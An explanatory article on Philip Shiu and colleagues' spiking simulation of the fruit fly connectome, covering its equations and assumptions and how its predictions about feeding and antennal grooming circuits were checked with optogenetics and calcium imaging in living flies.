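# Philip Shiu's fly brain model: its predictions about feeding and grooming, and how they were tested

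## How the model turns a wiring diagram into predictions

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons, few enough that researchers have traced nearly all of them, along with some 50 million synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes a signal to another. A map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome. The model uses FlyWire, the connectome of a single adult female's brain. A connectome can show that one neuron makes 40 synapses onto another, but it doesn't record activity, so it doesn't show what the second neuron does when the first fires.

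In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (*Nature*, October 2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used the FlyWire wiring diagram to simulate activity across the whole fly brain. They switched on chosen sensory neurons in the simulation, noted which other neurons fired, and then checked many of the results in living flies. The simulation included 127,400 neurons, all that proofreaders had finished in the release they used. FlyWire has since grown to 139,255 neurons.

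Shiu and his colleagues studied two behaviours. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart, to feed, and a fly wipes its antennae when something stimulates the touch and vibration sensors there. In both cases anatomists had already found the sensory neurons in the images, the behaviour is easy to see and score, and years of experiments provided results to compare with the model's predictions. The motor neurons that move the proboscis sit inside the brain, so the map contains the whole feeding path from taste to muscle command. Most other behaviours, including grooming, run through descending neurons, which leave the brain for the nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord). FlyWire holds only part of each descending neuron, so the grooming simulation stops there. The feeding and grooming circuits do not overlap, so grooming is a useful check on a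 model that the team had adjusted on feeding.

### The equations, and one spike worked through

Each simulated neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, about the simplest model neuron that still produces spikes. It adds up its inputs, slowly loses the charge again, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Two quantities describe its state: the membrane voltage $v$, and a synaptic input $g$, also in millivolts. They obey

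$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{\tau_m}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau_s}$$

The voltage $v$ moves towards the resting voltage plus the current value of $g$, with a time constant $\tau_m$ of 20 ms, while $g$ decays with a time constant $\tau_s$ of 5 ms. The resting voltage is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV. When $v$ crosses the threshold, the neuron spikes, $v$ returns to −52 mV and $g$ returns to zero. The neuron then cannot respond for 2.2 ms. Input that arrives during this time is lost, according to *The cyborg fly* (2026), a later study that reuses the same neuron model.

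A spike takes 1.8 ms to reach the receiving neuron, where it changes $g$ in one jump of

$$w = \pm\, n \times W_{\text{syn}}, \qquad W_{\text{syn}} = 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

Here $n$ is the number of synapses between the two neurons. The sign depends on the transmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases. The images do not label transmitters, so Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts one for each synapse from its appearance. If the software predicted GABA or glutamate at more than half of a neuron's output sites, they treated the whole neuron as inhibitory; otherwise they treated it as excitatory. The predictions assign acetylcholine, the main excitatory transmitter, to about 55 per cent of FlyWire's neurons, glutamate to 24 per cent and GABA to 14 per cent. They assign dopamine, octopamine or serotonin to the remaining 7 per cent, which the model also treats as excitatory.

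Apart from $W_{\text{syn}}$, the constants come from earlier work unrelated to feeding. The voltages and the membrane's electrical properties go back to *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017), which simulates the fly's internal compass. Kakaria and de Bivort chose values for a generic spiking neuron that also agreed with various recordings from flies.

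One spike is enough to show how little a single synapse does. Suppose it arrives at a resting neuron through $n$ synapses. The input jumps to $g_0 = 0.275\,n$ mV and starts fading at once; the voltage climbs towards it, but four times more sluggishly, and by the time the two meet the input has lost about 84 per cent of its initial value. Solving the two equations gives

$$v(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{g_0}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

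with $t$ in milliseconds. This peaks after about 9 ms, at 0.16 of $g_0$. One synapse thus lifts the voltage by roughly 0.043 mV, and to cover the 7 mV between rest and threshold takes about 160 synapses, all active at the same instant. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, who ran the same equations on another fly's wiring, give the same figure.

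Few pairs of neurons share that many synapses. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Intel's brain-inspired chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. Most of the connections they loaded had fewer than 100 synapses, although the largest had about 2,400. So a typical neuron fires only when many inputs arrive close together, either from many senders or repeatedly from the same one. Under steady input through $n$ synapses, the voltage rises on average by $n \times 0.275$ mV × firing rate × 0.005 s. At 100 Hz, about 50 synapses can hold a neuron at threshold, and twenty sensory neurons firing together can supply those with two or three synapses each. At 10 Hz, the neuron needs ten times as many synapses by the same calculation, or somewhat fewer in practice, because random input comes in bunches.

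### What the model leaves out

The equations leave out much of what a real fly brain does. Every simulated neuron has the same threshold and time constants, whatever its shape or receptors. The model omits neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as slower and wider-ranging signals, and gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons that the microscope images do not reveal. It treats dopamine and serotonin only as fast excitation, though in an animal they often act as neuromodulators, changing how other neurons respond. It also leaves out hunger and thirst. Synapse strengths never change, so the simulated fly cannot learn. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, tried to add learning by making one class of synapse changeable.

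Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, depending on the receptor on the receiving neuron, and nobody can yet tell which it does at each connection across the brain. Shiu and colleagues assumed it always inhibits, based on recordings from the fly's smell system. They also assumed that a connection's effect is proportional to its synapse count. In *Connectomes*, a review of the field, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) caution that the true relation between count and strength is poorly known and may not be linear.

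With no stimulus, every neuron in the model fires at 0 Hz. This is false of real flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), including Shiu, mentions sensory neurons that fire once or twice a second with nothing to sense. The assumption makes the results easy to read, since any spike must trace back to the stimulus, but it also means that inhibition shows up only in neurons that something else is already driving. An inhibitory spike pushes a resting neuron's voltage below its usual −52 mV, and the voltage gradually returns, but the neuron's output is zero throughout.

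In a living brain, an inhibitory neuron can trigger a behaviour by quieting a second inhibitory neuron that was suppressing that behaviour. Activating only the first neuron in the model has no effect, because the second was never firing. Minnick and colleagues found the same limit on a larger scale. When they activated parts of the central complex, a navigation centre whose outgoing synapses are mostly inhibitory, no other region responded.

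Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates, since a neuron that fires at 60 Hz in the simulation may fire at a different rate in a real fly. They rely instead on broad comparisons, such as whether a motor neuron fires less as bitter input increases. They also repeat each simulation over a range of input rates so that no conclusion depends on one arbitrary setting.

### The sugar simulation

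The sugar taste simulation was the template for the other tastes and, with small changes, for grooming. It starts with about 20 sugar-sensing neurons from the tip of the proboscis. Earlier work had identified these neurons by shape, and Shiu and colleagues confirmed the identification by grouping taste neurons according to their connections. They decided which group sensed sugar and which sensed water partly from the tastes that the neurons downstream respond to in real flies, so the simulation used some experimental knowledge of the feeding circuit from the start.

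They stimulated only the sugar neurons on the fly's left side, where the reconstruction is more complete. Each of these neurons received random events at a chosen average rate, and each event added 250 times $W_{\text{syn}}$, or almost 69 mV, to its voltage. That is about ten times the distance to threshold, so the neuron fires at every event. The experimenter therefore sets the sensory neurons' firing rate directly, and the model does not include sugar concentration. The rates ran from 10 to 200 Hz, a reasonable range for fly sensory neurons. At each rate they ran 30 one-second simulations, averaged the spikes, and counted any neuron above 0 Hz as responding.

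Forty-five neurons responded at 10 Hz and 455 at 200 Hz, still under 0.4 per cent of the brain. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila*, a study that used the same model to follow taste signals into the brain, also found that taste input generally reaches dozens to hundreds of neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total.

Several of the 16 motor neurons that move the proboscis responded. Shiu and colleagues used one of them, MN9, as their measure of feeding. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest of the proboscis's three segments, and this movement is visible to an observer. Nobody knows exactly how MN9's firing rate translates into movement, so the team assumed that more firing makes lifting more likely. There is one MN9 on each side, and in the simulation the one opposite the stimulated neurons fired more strongly. This agrees with how real flies curve the proboscis towards the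 side where they taste food. Later simulations used this opposite-side MN9 as the readout.

A neuron may respond to sugar without having any part in feeding. It might belong to a memory circuit, say, or to one that controls egg-laying. To find the neurons that matter for the proboscis, Shiu and colleagues took the 200 most active responders and ran two more sets of simulations:

- They activated each one alone, with no sugar, at 25 to 200 Hz. If MN9 fired, the neuron counted as *sufficient*.
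- They drove the sugar neurons again and removed all output from one responder at a time. If MN9's firing fell to 80 per cent of normal or less, the neuron counted as *required*.

Shiu and his colleagues ran the silencing test with the sugar neurons firing at eight different rates, from 50 to 120 Hz. They used a fairly lenient rule, counting a neuron as having an effect if silencing it lowered the firing of the motor neuron MN9 at any one of those rates. Silencing generally reduced MN9's firing most when the sugar neurons fired slowly. With stronger input, other routes to MN9 could make up for the silenced neuron.

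The model predicted that 47 neurons respond to sugar and are sufficient to drive MN9, and that 14 of those are also required. These predictions are about identifiable neurons, so experiments can contradict them.

The model's finding that sugar neurons make MN9 fire should not count as a successful prediction, because it is partly built in. Shiu and his colleagues set the model's only free parameter, $W_{\text{syn}}$, using this same circuit. They chose 0.275 mV because at that value sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz drive MN9 to roughly 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

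$W_{\text{syn}}$ multiplies every synapse in the brain by the same amount, which controls how far activity spreads. *From perception to valence*, a study of sweet taste, turned it up and down for that purpose. But $W_{\text{syn}}$ contains no information about which neurons lie on the route. That has to come from the wiring and the transmitter signs, and when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 almost always stayed silent. The tuning did not target the difference between the left and right MN9 or anything in the grooming circuit.

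### Testing a prediction in a living fly

Testing a claim about one kind of neuron requires a way to target only that kind, and flies are unusually well suited to this. Researchers can insert a gene for a protein called GAL4, which switches on a second inserted gene wherever it is present. Kyllmann and Keesey explain that in a more precise version, split-GAL4, two separate stretches of DNA control the two halves of GAL4, so only cells that make both halves have a working protein. Many split-GAL4 fly lines target a single cell type, a group of neurons that share shape and connections, often with one neuron on each side of the brain. Researchers can choose the second gene to suit the experiment.

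Optogenetics controls neurons through light-sensitive channels in their membranes. Shiu and colleagues used CsChrimson to make neurons fire under red light and GtACR1 to silence them under green light. Red light passes through the fly's outer shell, so the flies don't need surgery. In the activation experiments, they fixed flies to a glass slide with nail polish, turned on the laser, and scored whether each fly extended its proboscis within five seconds. The person scoring did not know which line each fly came from. Activating neurons with light corresponds to the model's test of sufficiency, and silencing them corresponds to its test of requirement.

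Calcium imaging tests the simpler claim that a neuron responds at all. It uses a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as happens when a neuron fires. The experimenter opens the fly's head, touches a drop of sugar water or another taste solution to the proboscis, and measures the change in brightness relative to the level beforehand. In the taste experiments, the microscope took more than a second to capture each complete image, far too long to detect single spikes. The method can show little more than whether a neuron responds, but that suits a model whose absolute firing rates are doubtful.

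The simulated conditions match the experimental ones less closely in the behavioural tests. A fly line usually targets every neuron of a cell type, on both sides of the brain, whereas the sugar simulation silenced neurons one at a time. The experimenter also sets the firing rate in the model, but the laser's effect on firing rate in the fly is unknown.

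## Feeding: switching neurons on and off with light

### Ten cell types the team already knew

Shiu and several of his colleagues had worked out part of the feeding circuit two years before they published the model. In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) started from 17 sugar-sensing neurons and traced their connections, largely by hand, through three layers of neurons to MN9. They then used light to activate the cell types for which they had fly lines, testing 30 flies per type. Ten types made flies extend the proboscis. Seven receive synapses directly from the sugar neurons, and two, Fdg and Bract, are one step further along the circuit. The tenth, Roundup, is a premotor neuron, which connects directly to the motor neuron.

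In 2024, Shiu and colleagues compared the model with these ten types. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar, and eight drove MN9 when activated alone. By the team's count, experiments had shown that flies need five of the ten for a normal response to sugar. The model correctly predicted three of those five. Simulated silencing of a fourth lowered MN9's firing by a statistically significant amount, but less than the 20 per cent cutoff.

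The ten-out-of-ten score is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. The 2022 study used the same brain images that underlie FlyWire and selected these neurons because they lay on a path from the sugar neurons to MN9, so a simulation of that wiring was very likely to activate them. The score should also be nine out of ten, because in the 2022 recordings a cell type called Usnea responded to water on the proboscis but not to sugar. The 2024 paper later lists Usnea's simulated sugar response as an error. Fdg did not respond to sugar on the proboscis either, but it did respond when the sugar neurons were activated directly with light.

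The silencing results are more informative and more mixed. In 2022 the team deprived flies of food for a day, offered them a weak sugar solution (50 mM sucrose, about 17 grams per litre) and silenced one cell type at a time. Silencing reduced proboscis extension for six of the seven types that sugar neurons contact directly, although in 2024 the team counted five. When they doubled the sugar concentration, silencing still had an effect for only two types. This matches the model, where silencing also matters most when the sugar input is weak.

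In the model, silencing Roundup has a stronger effect than silencing any other premotor neuron, but silencing it in flies did not change their response to 50 mM sucrose. The score of three out of five does not count such errors, because it covers only the neurons that flies do need.

### Why the model missed Phantom and Usnea

The two cell types that failed to drive MN9 in the simulation were Phantom and Usnea.

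Phantom is probably inhibitory, according to the transmitter software. It connects strongly to Scapula, another neuron that is probably inhibitory, and Scapula connects to Roundup. Shiu and colleagues suggest that in a living fly Scapula is active at rest and inhibits Roundup. Activating Phantom would then silence Scapula and stop this inhibition, allowing MN9 to fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The explanation fits the wiring but is still a guess. Recording from Scapula in an unstimulated fly could test it.

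Usnea is the more serious failure, because the model predicted neither of its effects. In flies, activating Usnea triggers proboscis extension, and silencing it weakens the response to sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing a neuropeptide, a kind of signal that the model omits. To check, they reduced the activity of the gene *Amontillado* in Usnea alone. This gene encodes an enzyme that flies need to make finished neuropeptides from larger proteins. These flies extended the proboscis less, as did flies with Usnea silenced.

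So Usnea seems to need neuropeptide processing to function, though the experiment doesn't identify the neuropeptide or the neurons that receive it. The model's lack of neuropeptides may not be the whole explanation. In the 2022 study, the software predicted that Usnea releases GABA, and an inhibitory neuron cannot drive MN9 in a model with no baseline activity, whatever else it releases. Usnea also connects back onto the sugar and water sensory neurons, so it may adjust how strongly they respond to a taste.

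### A screen of 106 cell types

The ten known types all trigger extension, so they can't show how often the model wrongly predicts that a neuron will do so. To test this, Shiu and colleagues used a collection of split-GAL4 lines covering 138 cell types in the suboesophageal zone, the part of the brain that receives taste signals and controls the mouthparts. Two sets of researchers searched for each type in FlyWire by different methods, and the team kept the 106 types on which both clearly agreed. They did not require a type to have a known link to sugar or to MN9.

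The team put ten flies of each line under red light and noted any movement of the proboscis. If any fly moved its proboscis, they bred a new batch and scored it specifically for lifting of the rostrum, again without knowing which line the flies came from. When a cell type had several lines, they used the one with the highest rate of lifting. They counted any rate above zero as positive.

In the simulation, they activated all the neurons of each type together at 50 Hz. If MN9 fired at all, they predicted that the rostrum would lift.

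| | Rostrum lifted in flies | Rostrum did not lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: MN9 fires | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model: MN9 silent | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. Most types have no effect on the rostrum, so even predicting "no extension" every time would be right about 92 of them, or 87 per cent, without identifying any activators. The model identified 10 of the 14 activators, or 71 per cent, and wrongly picked one other type. Eleven types picked at random would include one or two activators on average, so the wiring clearly carries a lot of information about which neurons can move the proboscis.

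Three of the four misses were Phantom, Usnea and Tentacular, another cell type that the software labels inhibitory. The model rarely predicted an effect that didn't occur. Most of its errors here were failures to predict the effects of neurons that work by inhibition or by slower chemical signals.

Some of the model's ten hits may not have been new. Nine of the ten types from 2022, all except one called Zorro, have lines in this same collection. If all nine were among the 106, the team already knew the effects of up to seven of the ten hits and two of the model's four misses. On that count, the screen found five new activators, and the model identified three of them with only four picks from the remaining 97 types. Four random picks would usually find none. The result still favours the model, but it rests on far fewer cases than the headline figure does.

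The choice of 50 Hz matters too, since nobody knows how fast the laser made these neurons fire. At 10 Hz the model picks only six types. The paper's sentence about them is garbled but appears to mean that five were correct. At 200 Hz the model makes five more false picks, for a total of six. If the correct picks stay at ten, accuracy is about 91 per cent at both 10 Hz and 200 Hz, even though the model misses nine activators at 10 Hz and only four at 200 Hz.

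A few of the 91 correct negatives may be weak activators. If activating a cell type made one fly in ten lift its rostrum, a test of ten flies would miss the effect about a third of the time. Hunger also affects the results. In the 2022 experiments, activating either of two cell types, Clavicle and G2N-1, produced more extension in food-deprived flies than in fed ones. The flies in the screen had food until shortly before the test, and the model does not include hunger.

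### Bitter and Ir94e neurons

Inhibition is visible in the model only when MN9 is already firing, so Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar neurons together with a second class of taste neuron and checked whether MN9's firing rate fell.

They began with bitter tastes, which were already known to stop flies from extending the proboscis. Adding bitter input to the simulation reduced MN9's firing, as expected. The 2022 study had found that some of this suppression happens downstream of G2N-1. When the team activated bitter neurons at the same time as sugar input, the response of Roundup, which is downstream of G2N-1, fell sharply, but G2N-1's own response did not change. The suppression probably acts through Scapula, which receives more than 150 synapses from bitter neurons.

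The second class was the Ir94e neurons, named after a receptor they carry. These taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt and, in females, to contact with male genitals. Earlier work suggested that they help attract flies to slightly salty food, but nobody had described how they affect proboscis extension. In the model they inhibited MN9, but less completely than bitter neurons did. Unlike strong bitter input, strong Ir94e input did not shut MN9 down when the sugar input was strong.

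To test both predictions, Shiu and colleagues bred flies with light-sensitive channels in either the bitter or the Ir94e neurons. They let the flies drink their fill of water, so that thirst would not make them extend the proboscis, and then touched sugar solution to it three times. A fly counted as responding if it extended its proboscis at least once. Each group had 26 to 32 flies.

| Neurons activated with light | Response to 50 mM sucrose | Response to 1 M sucrose |
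|---|---|---|
| Bitter | reduced | abolished |
| Ir94e | reduced | not abolished |

This is the clearest new prediction in the feeding work. Nobody knew beforehand how Ir94e neurons affect feeding, and the existing evidence suggested, if anything, attraction. The team had tuned $W_{\text{syn}}$ with the sugar neurons alone, so the tuning had not targeted the effect of Ir94e neurons. A quick look at the wiring would not have revealed that effect either, because in 2022 the team found no connections from Ir94e neurons to the neurons that sugar neurons contact directly. The inhibition must therefore reach MN9 by a less obvious route.

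The difference in effect between bitter and Ir94e neurons is weaker evidence than the inhibition itself, because light may have driven the Ir94e neurons less strongly. Their effect would then have been milder regardless of how they were wired.

A separate group, Guillemin, Li and colleagues (2024), also tested these neurons in *Taste cells expressing Ionotropic Receptor 94e reciprocally impact feeding and egg laying*. They offered 100 mM sucrose to flies from four lines that label Ir94e neurons. Activating the neurons reduced proboscis extension in only the two lines that label them most consistently. In another test, flies chose between two identical sugar sources, one of which switched on the red light whenever a fly touched it, and they preferred the other source.

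Guillemin and colleagues' remaining feeding tests gave weaker results. They made the Ir94e neurons sensitive to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and added it to one of two foods. The flies tended to avoid the food with capsaicin, but the effect was not statistically significant. Guillemin and colleagues conclude that Ir94e neurons cause a mild aversion to feeding, and say their results support the model's prediction. That seems fair, since the two groups found a limited effect in the same direction.

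Guillemin and colleagues found that these neurons have a second role, in egg-laying, which simulations that use MN9 as their only readout would not show. They traced connections in FlyWire from the Ir94e neurons to descending neurons that trigger egg-laying, and found that activating the Ir94e neurons made females lay more eggs. Amino acids, especially glutamate, strongly activated the Ir94e neurons. The researchers propose that a female who tastes amino acids eats less there and lays eggs instead, perhaps so that she doesn't compete with her own offspring for food.

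### Silencing the water pathway

Thirsty flies extend the proboscis to plain water, and the model predicts that water and sugar signals share much of their route to MN9. Shiu and colleagues simulated water as they had sugar, with the water-sensing neurons firing at 20 to 260 Hz. In the simulation, 39 neurons responded to water and were sufficient to drive MN9, and nine of them were also required.

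The team then tested eleven cell types in living flies. The model predicted that six of them were required for the response to water. In the model, the other five also respond to water, but silencing them has little effect on MN9. To make the flies thirsty, the team kept them in a sealed chamber with a drying agent for three hours. They then touched water to each fly's proboscis three times while green light silenced the chosen neurons. Each group had 30 to 50 flies.

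Silencing reduced extension for five of the six types predicted to be required (all except G2N-1) and had no effect for four of the five predicted not to be required (all except Usnea). The model's predictions were correct for nine of the eleven types, a good result on a small sample. Labelling six of the eleven types "required" at random would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time.

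Bract and Roundup are the most interesting of the five confirmed types because earlier results suggested that neither mattered for water. In 2022, neither had responded to water when imaged, and silencing them had not affected the response to sugar. The model predicted that both would matter for water, and experiments in flies confirmed this. Shiu and colleagues suggest that silencing a neuron and watching the behaviour is a more sensitive test than imaging its response.

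One of the two errors involves Usnea, which the model also got wrong in the sugar tests. The other involves G2N-1, which responds to sugar but not to water in recordings from flies, so the model seems to route water signals through a neuron that doesn't carry them.

The team also tested whether the sugar-sensing neurons contribute to the response to water. In the model, sugar and water input together activate MN9 synergistically, but earlier experiments had implicated only the water-sensing neurons in proboscis extension to water. When Shiu and colleagues silenced the sugar neurons, fewer flies extended their proboscis to water. This is consistent with a shared pathway, but the model doesn't fully explain it. Simulated sugar neurons are silent when only water is present, so silencing them has no effect. In a real fly, sugar neurons may fire a little at rest, bringing the shared neurons closer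 to threshold before the water arrives.

The reverse experiment is harder to interpret. Silencing the water-sensing neurons reduced the response to 50 mM sucrose, as expected if sugar and water share a pathway. But water-sensing neurons also respond to sucrose solution at that concentration, so silencing them removes part of the taste signal. That alone could reduce the response, even if the two pathways don't meet further on.

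## Calcium imaging of taste neurons and the grooming circuit

The silencing experiments don't show where in the brain sugar and water signals meet, because a neuron whose silencing weakens feeding may carry the taste signal or may only keep the motor neuron close to threshold. Calcium imaging shows whether a neuron responds to a taste, which is closer to the model's raw output, a list of neurons that fire. Imaging alone can't show that a neuron matters for feeding, so the most informative cases are neurons that researchers have both imaged and silenced.

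### Where sugar and water signals meet

Sugar and water neurons that both fire at 100 Hz in the model do not necessarily represent equally strong tastes. Shiu and colleagues therefore set each input to the rate that made MN9 fire at 40 Hz, then counted the neurons that responded. Sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, and 250 responded to both, about two-thirds of each set. The overlap was proportionally larger among neurons that can trigger feeding, since 30 of the 39 water-responsive neurons able to drive MN9 also responded to sugar.

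Bitter and Ir94e neurons lower MN9's firing, so the team set their input to the weakest level that cut that firing from 40 Hz to 1 Hz. Only two neurons responded to both sugar and bitter input, and 30 responded to both sugar and Ir94e input. These low counts make the pathways look more separate than they are. All four tastes together activated 613 neurons, only 95 more than sugar and water alone, which suggests that the bitter and Ir94e sets are fairly small and so have fewer neurons to share with other sets.

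The count also leaves out neurons that sugar excites and bitter inhibits. In 2022, Shiu and colleagues found that the inhibitory neuron Scapula, which passes bitter signals to Roundup, also connects to a second premotor neuron, Rounddown, but not to earlier neurons in the sugar pathway. Sugar and bitter signals therefore meet at Roundup, but bitter input alone would not make Roundup fire.

The small overlap between sugar and bitter agrees with the team's earlier recordings from 2022, in which none of nine sugar-responsive cell types responded to a mixture of bitter compounds.

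The team tested the water prediction with new recordings from two cell types, Fudog and Zorro. The flies used for the Fudog recordings had gone without food for 18 to 24 hours. For Zorro, the team imitated thirst by bathing the brain in a more concentrated salt solution for an hour. Both cell types responded to water, as the model predicted.

Counting the earlier recordings, five cell types that the model predicted would respond to both sugar and water do so in flies: Clavicle, Fudog, Phantom, Rattle and Zorro. Flies need three of the five for a normal feeding response to either taste.

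Fudog and Phantom are weaker evidence than the other three, because Shiu and colleagues used their responses to help decide which sensory neurons detect water. The group they labelled as water neurons connects strongly to Fudog and Phantom, so activating that group in the model was likely to activate both. The team did not use Clavicle, Rattle or Zorro to label the water neurons.

The overlap does not seem to begin in the sensory neurons. In *Drosophila gustatory projections are segregated by taste modality and connectivity*, researchers gave one class of taste sensory neuron a receptor for ATP, which these neurons don't normally detect. They then applied ATP to the proboscis and recorded from the other classes. Activating sugar or water neurons did not activate bitter neurons, or vice versa, and the researchers saw no interaction between sugar and water neurons. The signals must therefore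 meet further into the brain, as they do in the simulation.

Bract and Roundup are harder to explain, because flies need both for a normal response to water but neither responded to water when imaged. Shiu and colleagues suggest that imaging missed a weak response, which is plausible because calcium imaging can easily miss a few extra spikes.

A neuron can also be required without responding to the taste. If Roundup fires steadily at rest, silencing it would remove some of MN9's excitation whatever the fly was tasting. Silencing Roundup did not reduce the response to sugar, which counts against this explanation, but the sugar may have been a strong enough stimulus to make up for the loss. Electrical recordings from Roundup, which can detect single spikes, could show which explanation is right.

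### The grooming circuit before the model

Shiu and colleagues then applied the model to antennal grooming. Hampel, Franconville and colleagues (2015) had already worked out much of the circuit for this behavior in *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control*. It begins in Johnston's organ, a cluster of roughly 500 sensory neurons in each antenna that detect the antenna's movements. Some of these neurons excite two types of brain interneuron, aBN1 (one on each side of the brain) and aBN2 (several on each side). These interneurons act on descending neurons, including aDN1 and aDN2, which run to the part of the nerve cord that controls the front legs.

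Hampel and colleagues found these neurons by breeding flies with a heat-activated channel in one neuron type at a time. When warmed, flies with the channel in aDN1 groomed their antennae about 5 per cent of the time, and flies from one aBN2 line did so 66 per cent of the time.

The team used tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from passing on its signal, to find out which neuron types the grooming response needs. Blocking either aBN1 or aBN2 reduced the grooming that followed direct activation of the sensory neurons. The team also glued iron powder to the antennae and moved them with an electromagnet. Flies needed aBN1 to groom in response to this movement too, but the result for aBN2 depended on the fly line. Blocking aDN1, aDN2 and a third descending neuron together had no effect in either experiment, so other descending neurons can probably carry the command.

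The team activated the sensory neurons in dissected nervous systems and recorded calcium signals. aBN1, aBN2 and aDN1 responded clearly, but aDN2 responded only weakly.

### Recovering the known circuit

The grooming simulation starts from 147 sensory neurons in Johnston's organ. Hampel, Eichler and colleagues had traced these neurons in *Distinct subpopulations of mechanosensory chordotonal organ neurons elicit grooming* (2020), using the same brain images that underlie FlyWire. Shiu and colleagues made all 147 fire at rates from 20 to 220 Hz, and aBN1, aBN2, aDN1 and aDN2 all responded.

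They then repeated the two tests they had used for feeding on the 300 most active neurons, this time measuring the descending neurons instead of MN9. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four neurons made aDN1 fire when activated alone: aBN1, aDN2 and two others that made it fire at less than 2 Hz. With the sensory neurons firing at 140 Hz, aDN1's firing fell by more than 20 per cent when the team silenced any one of three neurons, which were aBN1, aDN2 and a descending neuron they assigned to the aBN2 class.

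| | Activation triggers grooming in flies | Blocking reduces grooming in flies | Drives aDN1 in the model | Required for aDN1 in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aBN1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| aBN2 | yes | yes, but not in every test | weakly at most | one descending member |
| aDN2 | yes | no, even with the other aDNs blocked | yes | yes |

Here the simulation recovered only known results. The team already knew about the four types and had found them in FlyWire by their shape. The simulation is still informative because it used only a set of sensory neurons and a descending neuron to narrow 300 candidates to a handful, most of them already known to belong to the circuit.

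The model matches the experiments least well for aBN2. Activating aBN2 in flies produces a lot of grooming and excites aDN1, but in the model no single aBN2 neuron drives aDN1 strongly. This may be because the experiments activated three or five aBN2 neurons together, depending on the fly line, while the simulation activated one at a time.

The descending neuron that the team assigned to aBN2 may not belong to it either. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) identified three aBN2 neurons on the left side of the brain, all of which stay within the brain. They belong to a family of 21 neurons that share a developmental origin, and three others in that family are descending neurons. The neuron in the simulation could be one of those three.

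aDN1 is also a less certain measure of grooming than MN9 is of feeding. MN9 directly controls the muscle movement that the team scored, but flies groom normally with aDN1 blocked. A neuron that aDN1 needs in the model may therefore not be one that the fly needs for grooming.

### A new prediction about two groups of sensory neurons

Two groups of neurons in Johnston's organ, JO-CE and JO-F, trigger grooming. JO-CE neurons respond when something pushes or pulls the antenna. Nobody has found a stimulus that activates JO-F neurons in recordings, although silencing them reduces grooming when a magnet moves the antennae. The fly line that Hampel and colleagues used in 2015 to activate the sensory neurons labelled both groups, so those experiments could not show whether the two groups affect aBN1 differently.

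Synapse counts suggest that both JO-CE and JO-F neurons should activate aBN1. JO-CE neurons make 103 synapses onto aBN1, and JO-F neurons make 78. At 0.275 mV per synapse and with no other input, aBN1's average voltage would reach threshold if all the JO-CE neurons fired steadily at about 50 Hz, or all the JO-F neurons at about 65 Hz. Both rates are well within the range the team simulated.

In the full simulation, however, JO-CE neurons activated aBN1 strongly and JO-F neurons did not. To test this, Shiu and colleagues bred flies with light-sensitive channels in either the JO-CE or the JO-F neurons and a calcium indicator in aBN1. They delivered two-millisecond pulses of light and recorded aBN1's response in at least five flies per group. As in the simulation, JO-CE neurons activated aBN1 strongly and JO-F neurons did not.

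This is the most persuasive result in the grooming work, because the prediction was new and differed from what one would expect from the synapse counts. However, it concerns only one target neuron in a small number of flies, and half of it rests on the absence of a response. The light could also have caused that absence by activating the JO-F neurons only weakly. Hampel and colleagues showed in 2020 that light can activate these neurons in freely moving flies, nearly all of which briefly walked backwards and then groomed, but the strength of activation may have differed between the two experiments.

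The simulation also suggests why JO-F neurons fail to activate aBN1. JO-F neurons excite three neurons, probably inhibitory, that connect directly to aBN1 and could cancel the excitation. When Shiu and colleagues silenced all three in the model, JO-F neurons did activate aBN1. The team did not test this in flies. Repeating the recording with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibitory receptors, would be one way to test it. Hampel and colleagues used the drug in 2015 to show that aBN2 inhibits aDN2 through another neuron. Silencing only the three candidate neurons would be a more specific test.

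### How JO-F neurons could still trigger grooming

Since JO-F neurons trigger grooming without strongly activating aBN1, they probably do so through other neurons. Calle-Schuler and colleagues report that both JO-CE and JO-F neurons connect to aBN1, but only JO-F neurons also connect to aBN2 and aDN2. Activating either aBN2 or aDN2 is enough to make a fly groom, so JO-F signals could bypass aBN1 through one or both of them.

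Nobody has shown that these connections are strong enough. Blocking aBN2 while activating only JO-F neurons would test the first route. The duration of grooming doesn't show which route is used, because the results for JO-F neurons conflict. Activating aBN2 makes flies groom long after the light goes off, while activating aDN2 makes them groom only until it goes off. When JO-F neurons were activated, grooming could continue after the light went off in 2015 experiments, but it stopped while the light was still on in 2020 experiments.

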